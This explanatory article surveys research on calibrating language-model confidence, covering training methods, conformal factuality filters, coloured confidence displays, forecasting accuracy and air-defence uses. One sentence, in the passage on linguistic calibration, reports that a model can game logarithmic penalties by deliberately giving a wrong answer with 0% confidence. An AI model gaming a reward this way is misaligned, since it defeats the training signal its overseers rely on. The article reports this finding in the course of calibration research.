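$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "60" a probability of 0.4. The penalty is 0.69 if the answer is wrong and 0.07 if it is right. Training on many answers moves probability towards the number closest to the model's true chance of being right. Nobody has to know that chance in advance, because the training only requires each answer to be marked right or wrong.

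The method needed 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. Li and colleagues applied it to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. When the Llama model was asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number, its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65, although the training had not covered those labels.

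Most people can't retrain a commercial model, so Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Over five sets of questions, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. The average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.63, so the smaller model's ratings were mostly an improvement in calibration and only slightly better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

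### Training data without low confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to teach the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to state how consistently it gets a question right. The author registered the plan before running the evaluation. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Setting these targets requires an answer key because they measure correctness, not just agreement among the answers.

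The plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. As a result, nearly all the targets were close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. These results met the registered criteria for stopping.

The author then ran an unregistered experiment that restored the other 893 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. It stayed at 0.50 when the author assigned the same targets to questions at random, so the improvement did not come just from practice at stating numbers. But accuracy was again about 50%, and the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave at 95% and 22% of those it gave at 5%.

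Both labels are wrong, but counting how often the answers in each group were right can correct them. With 77% and 22% as the new labels, this model would have a two-stage display that, because of the model's training, separates answers far better than the one in the worked example, where the groups were right 75% and 50% of the time.

It is less clear how well the gain carries over to other questions. On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which the author can't fully explain. The training also changed the format of the model's replies, and the result comes from one model and one training run.

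A similar lack of low numbers can hold back reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled responses to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it generates. Wang and colleagues show that if $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states a number, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward, the push on that number's score is

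$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model states 30% only once in a thousand responses, the push towards 30% is tiny, however well that number would score.

While Qwen3-8B was being trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. Across all the mathematics tests, however, the trained model had a higher AUROC than the original (0.82 compared with 0.72).

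Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the responses to a question are right, each right response gets a target of 70% and each wrong one a target of 20%, so the average target is still 40%. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0% or 100%. The model learns low confidence from wrong responses, but the training excludes the reasoning in those responses so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it.

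The table compares results before and after training. The method in the last row combines CalibSFT with the reward from Damani and colleagues. "Familiar" questions resemble the training questions, which are mathematics problems in the last row and HotpotQA questions in the other rows.

| Training | Model | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
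| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

Every method helped on unfamiliar questions, but an ECE of 0.13 to 0.25 is too high for a display's percentages to be trustworthy. Even the highest AUROC in the table, 0.71, is well below the chemical plant detector's 0.89. The models are all small by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently to the same training.

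### New questions, models and prompts

A correction describes one model answering one kind of question, so it can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the model doesn't. GPT-4o's usual stated confidence is about 90%, but its answers were right for 97% of school science questions and 36% of logic puzzles. If a designer pooled equal numbers of its answers to each, the correction would change 90% to about 67%. That figure would be accurate for the pool as a whole, but about 30 points too low for the science questions and about 30 points too high for the puzzles.

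Shen's best temperature for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated 95% therefore stayed at 95% on the science questions but became 58% on TruthfulQA. Shen also reused thresholds meant to keep errors below 20% on the science questions for TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded the limit, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

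The effect of a correction also depends on whether it is carried from easy problems to hard ones or the other way around. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's answers on easy arithmetic problems and applied it to hard ones, which lowered the ECE by 0.21. A correction fitted to the hard problems raised the ECE on the easy ones by 0.19. Because it had been fitted to many confident errors, it lowered the confidence of answers that were mostly right.

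A correction fitted to one model can be useless for another, even when the questions stay the same. Ma and colleagues applied a temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B's token probabilities to Llama on the same easy problems, and Llama's ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.82. Since Llama was right 82% of the time, the corrected confidence must have been close to zero for nearly every answer. Two versions of one commercial model probably differ less than Qwen and Llama, but a designer can't know how much the record has changed without scoring new answers.

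There is less evidence on whether a correction fitted to one prompt works with another. Shen reworded the prompt for three models and found that they were still overconfident and that post-hoc calibration still worked, but this doesn't answer that question. The low correlations between confidence formats in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment give a reason to doubt that a correction would carry over, as does the 16-point change in P(True) when an answer moved from the user's message to the assistant's.

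A designer who changes the model, the prompt or the kind of question therefore needs to check the labels again. Estimating the accuracy of a 75% stage to within 10 points takes about 73 newly scored answers from that stage. That many answers is enough to detect a failure as large as Llama's, but a drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

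## Showing graded confidence in generated text

A corrected confidence label applies to one answer, just as an amber light applies to one container. But chatbots mostly write paragraphs, and a single paragraph can easily make 20 claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For the whole paragraph to be free of errors 95% of the time, each claim would have to be true about 99.7% of the time.

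Errors in the same text are often related, though. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography will be wrong. When each claim is right 95% of the time, the chance that a paragraph of 20 claims has no errors can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the errors are related. It is 95% if the claims are always all true or all false, and 0% if no two errors ever occur together, because every paragraph then contains exactly one false claim.

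### Splitting a text and scoring its claims

A graded display for text needs a program that splits the text into claims, scores each claim, compares the scores with one or more thresholds, and then shows, marks or withholds each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used GPT-4 for nearly all of this. They prompted it to break its own answer into small, independent claims, and in a later prompt had it merge the remaining claims into prose without adding anything.

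The paper tested two practical ways of scoring claims. In the first, GPT-4 gave each claim a number from 0 to 1. The prompt reserved 1 for obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so this score partly measures how well known a fact is. In the second, GPT-4 answered the original question five more times and checked whether each new answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. This frequency score worked better, but like any measure of agreement, it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

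The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one claim. "He was born on July 30, 1942 in Toronto" could be one claim, two, or four. If only the day is wrong, the share of false claims is 100% when the sentence counts as one claim and 25% when it counts as four. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) does not define the boundaries of a claim and assumes that a splitting program exists. A measured hit rate for claims is therefore valid only for the splitting program used to measure it.

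Claims can also depend on one another. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's test problems, which asked for the value of $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, GPT-4 wrongly gave the middle term as $i$ (it is $-i$) and concluded that the sum was $3i$. Deleting only the faulty step would have left that conclusion unsupported. The filter instead left a useful partial solution, with the middle term still to work out, but scoring claims separately does not guarantee this. The 2025 paper on coherent factuality therefore treats a solution as a graph that links each claim to those it depends on, and requires the remaining claims to make sense in order. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this assumes someone knows the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

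Other failures occur even when every claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a text is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. For example, a text might say, "The treasurer resigned in March. In March, auditors found that money was missing." Both sentences may be true, but many readers will infer that the treasurer took the money. The text never states this, so there is no claim to score.

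Filtering can also remove a model's own statement of uncertainty. When Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 about John Estes, it listed four people with that name and added that it needed more information to pick the right one. The filtered version described only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. A reader looking for a different John Estes would see no sign that there were others.

Omissions receive no score either. An answer about a medicine might state the correct dose but leave out a dangerous interaction with another drug, and every claim in it would still get a high score. The chemical plant's alarm checks every container, including the ones it wrongly passes, but a text display checks only what the model wrote. Omissions are easier to find in a summary, because a reader can compare it with the original, whereas for most questions put to a chatbot nobody has a list of everything the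 answer should contain. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies thresholds to the importance of content in summarization.

### A threshold for the whole text

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, sets the threshold so that a chosen share of filtered texts contain no false claims at all. It starts with a held-out set of $n$ texts whose claims someone has already checked. For each text, the designer records the highest score that any false claim received. This is the lowest the threshold could be without letting a false claim through. The designer then sorts these $n$ numbers from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

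$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the share of texts allowed to contain an error and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are nine checked texts, and the highest-scoring false claim in each has a score of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, respectively. To allow errors in 20% of texts, the designer takes the eighth score, 0.80, since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and keeps only claims that score above it. If a new text has five claims scoring 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the reader sees the first three.

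The new text also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which one it is. If the new text comes from the same source as the nine old ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold and the filter removes every false claim, so the probability of removing them all is 80%.

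As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains, the probability in standard conformal prediction lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. With 50 checked texts and a target of 80%, it is at most about 82%. The formula also gives the minimum number of texts for each target. Nine texts are too few for a target of 95%, because the designer would need the tenth number in a list that has only nine. A 95% target requires at least 19 texts, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

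This avoids the problem of the 20 claims because each text counts as a single case, so the errors within a text need not be independent.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold then has to be so high that hardly any claims survive, like a red light that is trustworthy only because it almost never comes on. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies models that look up documents before answering, finds that the choice of claim score is critical to how well the filtering works.

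Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three sets, checking GPT-4's claims by hand. Only about 25% of the biographies were fully correct before any claims were removed. Using the frequency score, they raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about the same amount. Biographies lost the most claims because GPT-4 made the most errors in them.

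### What the guarantee leaves open

The 80% is an average over all texts from the same source. If half the questions concern famous people and half concern obscure ones, the filter could produce correct texts 98% of the time for the famous people and 62% for the obscure ones. A reader who asks about someone obscure would then be wrong to rely on the 80%, but the screen would not show this.

Such differences arise because standard conformal factuality uses the same threshold for every prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold vary with the prompt, but it instead guarantees that a set of several answers contains at least one correct answer, which the reader still has to identify.

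The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets that the designer might have collected. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 texts in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The average result was very close to the target, but individual results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They could manage with fewer examples than Shen, for whom 200 questions were often too few, partly because Shen wanted 95% certainty that one particular threshold would work, which is a stronger requirement. Neither kind of guarantee holds if the questions change after the designer has set the threshold.

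Someone also has to decide which claims in the held-out set are true. Mohri and Hashimoto did this themselves because they had found many errors in earlier work by paid online annotators. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a program to check whether a reference text supports each claim. This takes much less human work, but the guarantee then covers only what the program marks as true.

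The filter leaves the reader with less text. For one athlete, it removed the entire biography, leaving only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker standard, under which a biography passes if at least 70% of its remaining claims are true. They report that the filter then removed fewer claims, but describe the gain as small.

Conformal factuality is a binary alarm that either keeps a claim or removes it. A designer could make it graded by computing two thresholds. In the example with nine texts, the threshold is 0.95 for a 90% target and 0.80 for an 80% target, so claims above 0.95 could appear in dark type and those between 0.80 and 0.95 in grey. The 80% is the chance that no false claim remains anywhere in the text, not the chance that a grey claim is true. If 100 filtered texts have ten claims each and 20 of the texts contain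 one false claim, 98% of the claims are true. To find the positive predictive value (PPV) of the grey stage, the designer would have to count how many grey claims were true, as with the amber containers.

### Coloured numbers in search results

A designer can mark doubtful claims for readers to check instead of deleting them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, first showed why readers might need such marks. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. In the last comparison, the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of those using the model, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who saw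 the wrong figure asked the model about it again.

In a second experiment, 120 people used the language model GPT-3. One group saw measurements coloured red or green, one saw only the red, and one saw plain text. Red meant that the model had given the number's main token a probability of 50% or less, and green meant more than 50%.

| Display | Chose the right car in the hard comparison |
|---|---|
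| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

People did significantly better with either coloured version than with plain text, mostly because they checked more. Among people whose first question asked for the full comparison, only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group asked a useful follow-up question, in both the easy comparison and the hard one. In the coloured groups, 5 of 24 did so in the easy comparison and 15 of 31 in the hard one. So the colours directed most of the checking to the comparison that needed it. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study could not direct checking this way because they were placed at random.

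However, the experimenters arranged for the colours to be informative. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the hard comparison. For that question, they chose a case where the model was likely to be wrong and unsure. People therefore had little chance to see a wrong number in green, which might have misled them more than plain text would. The results show that people can use a good signal, but they don't show how often token probabilities provide one.

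### Highlights in computer code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model and ten minutes to correct it. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with a weak signal (highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned low probability) and once with a strong one (highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit).

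To predict the edits, the researchers asked six other programmers per task to correct the same solutions, then highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed. They set the token probability threshold at 0.694 so that both displays highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
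| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. The advantage over no highlights was not quite significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant either. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, because 70% of programmers ran out of time both with no highlights and with probability-based highlights, compared with 44% with edit-based highlights.

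When programmers saw no highlights, they changed about 21% of all tokens and about 23% of the tokens that the probability display would have marked. The display was therefore almost as uninformative as the yellow light on the three-stage alarm. Improbable tokens often occur where the model had several good options, such as the name of a new variable, and these need no correction.

For the edit-based display, the figure was about 47%, much higher than 21% but lower than expected, given that at least two thirds of the first group had changed these tokens. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the drop to the small first group and the time limit. Choosing the tokens with the highest edit rates among only six people also tends to pick some whose rates were high by chance. Labelling these highlights "67% likely to need editing" would have overstated the rate for the new group.

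The edit-based display came close to marking the known errors because the first group had corrected the same code. An ordinary user would have no such record of corrections for newly written code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on large logs of programmers' edits, but they did not test one.

One coding task also provides an example of an omission. The edit-based display highlighted a single unwanted "0". Deleting it made the program pass the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the edit-based highlights for this task submitted the program with that fault, about the same proportion as in the other conditions, but they finished sooner. They may have relied too much on the unmarked code, though the numbers are too small to tell.

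In interviews, programmers preferred shading to exact percentages, which they found distracting. They also disliked a single score for the whole program, because it didn't help them find the error. One said that 80% and 90% felt much the same. A few shades with known hit rates might therefore suit them better than precise numbers.

Neither experiment tested such a display. Spatharioti and colleagues set their threshold at a token probability of 50%, which is not a measure of how often red numbers were wrong. The edit-based highlights came closest because they used a measured rate, but they had only one stage. The rate also measured how often people edited a token, and people may edit tokens for reasons other than an error.

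### Passages that lead to calibrated forecasts

A third option is to train the model to include its confidence in the passage itself. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge a passage by what a reader can predict after reading it. The reader reads the passage, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is calibrated for that reader if answers the reader puts at 70% are right 70% of the time. With this definition, researchers can train the model without deciding what counts as a claim, but the result depends on the reader and the questions.

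Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in two stages. First, the model as it was before this training wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model summarised them in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would give roughly those percentages. Llama 2 then learned to write such summaries directly.

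The second stage used reinforcement learning. A program that stood in for a human reader read each paragraph and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer:

$$R = \ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question, paragraph})$$

In one example, the trained model wrote that the book with a boy in an apple barrel had a 75% chance of being *Treasure Island* and a 15% chance of being *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. If a reader adopts these figures, the model receives a reward of $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$, since *Treasure Island* is correct. If the other book had been correct, the reward would have been $\ln 0.15 = -1.90$.

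Damani and colleagues found that a model can exploit logarithmic penalties by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This would not work here, because the reward depends on the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer.

The table compares this model with a version of Llama that Band and colleagues trained only to be correct. People made the forecasts in the first row, and programs produced the results in the other rows. The biography results are for individual claims.

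| Test | Accuracy, trained to be correct | ECE | Accuracy, trained for calibrated forecasts | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 60% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.12 |
| School science | 56% | 0.44 | 57% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38% | 0.62 | 39% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 40% | 0.60 | 47% | 0.27 |

In every row, the first model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, as happens when a reader treats every answer as certain. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people take plain statements as certain. Much of the improvement therefore comes from stating any doubt at all. Stating the same percentage every time could also have lowered the ECE, but in Band and colleagues' plots for trivia, the forecasts covered a wide range and matched the observed frequencies fairly well.

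The model had been trained only on trivia, and its calibration was much worse on biomedical questions and biographies. Part of the higher accuracy on biographies comes from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the model used "certain" for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1, and gave 75% confidence to the claim that he had been chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". It is unclear whether the second claim would be true if he had worked for only one of those teams.

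The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages. Ordinary readers would use their own knowledge and might see vaguer phrases. Llama 2 is also old and small by current standards, so a newer model might do better with the same training.

### Whether calibration has to come from outside

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a language model can't supply calibrated confidence by itself. In their view, the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they do. Because the model's stated confidence is just more generated text, they conclude that calibration has to come from an outside procedure, such as temperature scaling or a conformal method. They add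 that a model trained to continue text has no natural way to decline to answer.

For decisions in areas such as insurance or network security, they propose a "Large Quantitative Model" trained directly on numerical records. A language model would only translate the user's question into a query and put the result into words. Their main evidence is a security system that detects intruders moving between computers. In that system, a separate model decides whether to raise the alarm, with a PPV of 0.91 and a hit rate of 0.87, and a language model writes the explanation. All three authors are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and have worked on systems of the kind they propose.

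This division of work resembles a spoken likelihood alarm, where a detector determines the grade and the voice only announces it. This arrangement suits problems with a defined event and a large numerical record. It is less clear what would serve as the detector for a question about a novel or a biography.

The argument about learning from human expressions of confidence applies well to pre-training, but less well to later training that compares each stated probability with the outcome, as Band and colleagues' method does. Their method rewarded the model for leading readers to accurate forecasts, whether or not it expressed confidence the way people usually do.

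Vandeventer and colleagues also prove a limit on what a model can learn from a description of data. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and the description leaves 5 bits of uncertainty, as much as a choice among 32 equally likely answers. Their formula implies that any model with only the description will be wrong at least 40% of the time, however large it is. The limit applies to accuracy but not to calibration, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence rating can still be perfectly calibrated.

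The two positions are closer than they appear, because both need a record of right and wrong answers. Band and colleagues use that record to change the model, while an outside procedure uses it to adjust or filter the model's output. Vandeventer and colleagues describe their class of model as calibrated "by construction", but the version they outline is calibrated with held-out data and conformal methods, the same procedures they count as outside additions when applied to a language model.

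Researchers still disagree about how far each kind of calibration can be trusted on new questions. Training can teach a model to attach different odds to different claims in one paragraph, but Band and colleagues found that these odds become less accurate on unfamiliar topics. A threshold set outside the model can also fail on such topics, but it is easier to repair because a designer can recompute it from newly checked texts without retraining the model or needing access to its weights.

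## Rare events, deception and missing feedback in military use

Someone has to mark a model's answers right or wrong, whether a designer trains the model to state calibrated confidence or corrects its stated confidence from outside. A military staff may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right, and sometimes it never finds out. It also faces an opponent who gains when its warnings are wrong. How much these problems matter depends on the task.

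### Three tasks for an air-defence staff

An air-defence staff could use a language model to extract the reported identity of each aircraft from incoming messages, to judge whether a track (the path that sensors record for one object) is hostile, or to recommend what to do.

| | Extract a reported identity | Judge whether a track is hostile | Recommend an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the staff define a wrong answer? | Yes, one that differs from the message | Mostly, after agreeing what "hostile" means | No, it depends on aims and on what other actions would have led to |
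| How often do the important cases occur? | Often enough to count | Very rarely in peacetime, far more often in war | Each situation is nearly unique |
| Does anyone learn the truth? | Yes, by rereading the message | Sometimes, mostly for tracks that someone investigates | Only for the action taken |
| Can an opponent shape the input? | Yes, but a faithful copy of a false report is still a correct extraction | Yes, with disguises and decoys | Yes, and the opponent also reacts to the action |

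Extracting information from messages is similar to the chemical plant case. A reader who spends one minute on each message could check 1,000 in about 17 hours. If 2% of the extractions are wrong, the check would find about 20 errors, enough for a rough count at each stage of a display. But the resulting label covers only whether the model copied the report correctly, not whether the report is right. If the model copies identities correctly 99% of the time and the reports are right 90% of the time, the identity on the screen is right only about 89% of the time. An operator who sees "99%" next to an aircraft's name could easily take it as the chance that the identity is right.

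Judging whether a track is hostile is harder because the base rate is low and unstable. With evidence as strong as the plant's red light, a red track would have a 0.16% chance of being hostile if 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, and a 64% chance if 1 in 10 is. The base rate could rise from the first level to the second overnight if a war began.

The record will also lack outcomes for tracks that nobody investigates. Suppose the staff investigates 100 tracks marked red and finds that 60 are hostile, but never investigates the 9,900 marked green. The positive predictive value (PPV) of red is 0.60, but the staff cannot calculate the hit rate from this record. It is 100% if no green track was hostile and 60% if 40 of them were.

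Unlike a fault in a chemical plant, a hostile pilot can try to avoid detection by flying like an airliner. If this lowered the average score of hostile aircraft by one standard deviation, then with the plant's sensitivity and thresholds, red would light up for about 14% of them instead of 46%, and green for about 20% instead of 3%. An opponent could also exploit the cry-wolf effect by sending harmless decoys that set off the red stage until the staff stops responding.

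A recommendation doesn't fit the alarm model. If the staff follows advice to send up fighters, it never sees what would have happened if the fighters had stayed on the ground. The language model could instead make conditional forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the aircraft turns back if the fighters take off and a 40% chance if they don't. Each forecast can have a clear outcome, but the staff will learn only one of them. The commander would still have to decide whether the better odds are worth the risk of escalation.

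### What one probability leaves out

Even if everyone agrees on what "hostile" means, a single probability can fail to show why the staff is unsure. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes a mathematical method (not a language model) from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory for combining evidence about a target's identity. The meaning of the number matters because rules of engagement set how confident a staff must be in that identity before it attacks.

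Detection theory deals with imprecise evidence. Farrell adds three more difficulties: the evidence may concern a different object, sources may conflict, and the true identity may not be on the list of possibilities.

In one of his examples, the evidence about one track gives a belief of 0.9 to type A and 0.1 to type B, and the evidence about another track gives the reverse. The tracks then cross, and nobody can tell which object is which. The method combines the two sets of beliefs by multiplying them. The combination in which both pieces of evidence point to A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the one in which both point to B gets the same weight. The remaining 0.82 goes to "A or B". Splitting that evenly gives each track a 50% chance of being type A.

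The staff knows that there is probably one object of each type. Two separate amber lights could not show this, because a system would show the same 50% for two objects that nobody had ever identified. Suppose a new report makes one track nine times as likely to be B as A. If one treats the beliefs as ordinary probabilities, Bayes' rule makes that track 90% likely to be B and the other about 76% likely to be A, although nobody has looked at the other track again. For two unidentified objects, the same report would leave the other track at 50%.

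Farrell illustrates conflict between sources with a known puzzle about two doctors. One says that a patient's headaches are 99% likely to come from a migraine and 1% likely to come from a stroke. The other says 99% allergies and 1% stroke. Multiplying the two doctors' probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a 100% chance of a stroke, because only stroke got some probability from both doctors. Farrell's method does not rescale, so it leaves 0.01% on stroke and assigns the other 99.99% to the possibility that none of the listed diagnoses is correct.

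The 99.99% measures how much the doctors disagree, and one of them may be wrong, so it doesn't show, as Farrell concludes, that the patient almost certainly has something neither doctor considered. His rule for cases where only one source is reliable would put 98% on "migraine or allergies". The puzzle also depends on each doctor giving zero probability to the other's main diagnosis. If each had given 98% to their own main diagnosis and 1% to the other's, ordinary multiplication would put stroke at about 0.5%. So a system based on ordinary probabilities can cope with conflict if it never rules anything out completely and includes "something else" as an option.

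Either approach lets a designer show conflict between sources separately from likelihood, much as ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence in the sources. This would help staff decide what to do when a track is rated 50% likely to be hostile. They need another sensor reading if the rating comes from having little evidence, but if it comes from two sources disagreeing, they need to find out which one is wrong.

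When the evidence isn't enough to identify the exact type, the method can also report a broader category, such as "fighter" instead of one of three fighter types. Broader labels are right more often, so a designer would have to measure the PPV separately for each level of detail.

### Scoring forecasts years later

Delayed outcomes slow scoring but don't prevent it. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa over roughly six years. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, ranging from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

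Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts and the rest were explanations or conditional forecasts. The analysts gave numbers to 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts and left the others without them because they considered words like "could" and "might" too vague to convert. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was imprecise. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained, or 39% of the original judgements.

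These forecasts were very good. Their AUROC was 0.94, or a d′ of about 2.2 under the normal-curve assumptions. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for stating the base rate every time, and adding the ambiguous cases back with partial scores raised it only to 0.090. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later article in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, also found very good calibration in 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words.

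The analysts were underconfident, especially on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this is because analysts have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers. Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts by making each one more extreme, using a formula equivalent to temperature scaling. The best temperature was about 0.45, which turns 75% into 92% and reduces the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the temperature using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, though with one parameter and 1,514 forecasts this probably made little difference. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts. If an agency did adopt a correction, readers who already adjust for its caution would have to stop doing so.

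This record is encouraging, but it has two limits as a model for a warning display. Managers and colleagues had reviewed the forecasts, so the score reflects an organisation's work rather than one person's stated confidence. The outcomes were also split about 40% to 60%, whereas a surprise attack is much rarer. Even if none of 300 events that analysts rated at 1% had happened, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and it would take far more cases to tell 1% from 0.1%.

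### Language models as forecasters

A developer would probably replace a language model several times in six years, so the model's record could be out of date before it was complete. Backtesting avoids the wait by asking about past events while giving the model only information from before they happened. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let eight models search an archive and web pages that a program had screened for later information. A staff could do the same only if it had kept its messages as they stood at the time and knew the outcomes.

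OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058. Because the ten bins held so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with forecasts spread evenly over the scale would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so the test could hardly show better calibration than this. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same Brier score but an ECE of 0.110. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, better forecasters generally also had lower calibration errors. Accuracy may be a rough guide to calibration when models are very different, but a poor one when they are about equally accurate.

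The average also includes large failures. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have received, whether or not the models searched. On geopolitical questions, searching helped little or even hurt, perhaps because much of what the models found was commentary and competing predictions. Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes applied correct evidence to the wrong case, such as using one coin's production schedule for another coin. This is the same kind of error as attaching a report to the wrong track, and a confidence number would not reveal it.

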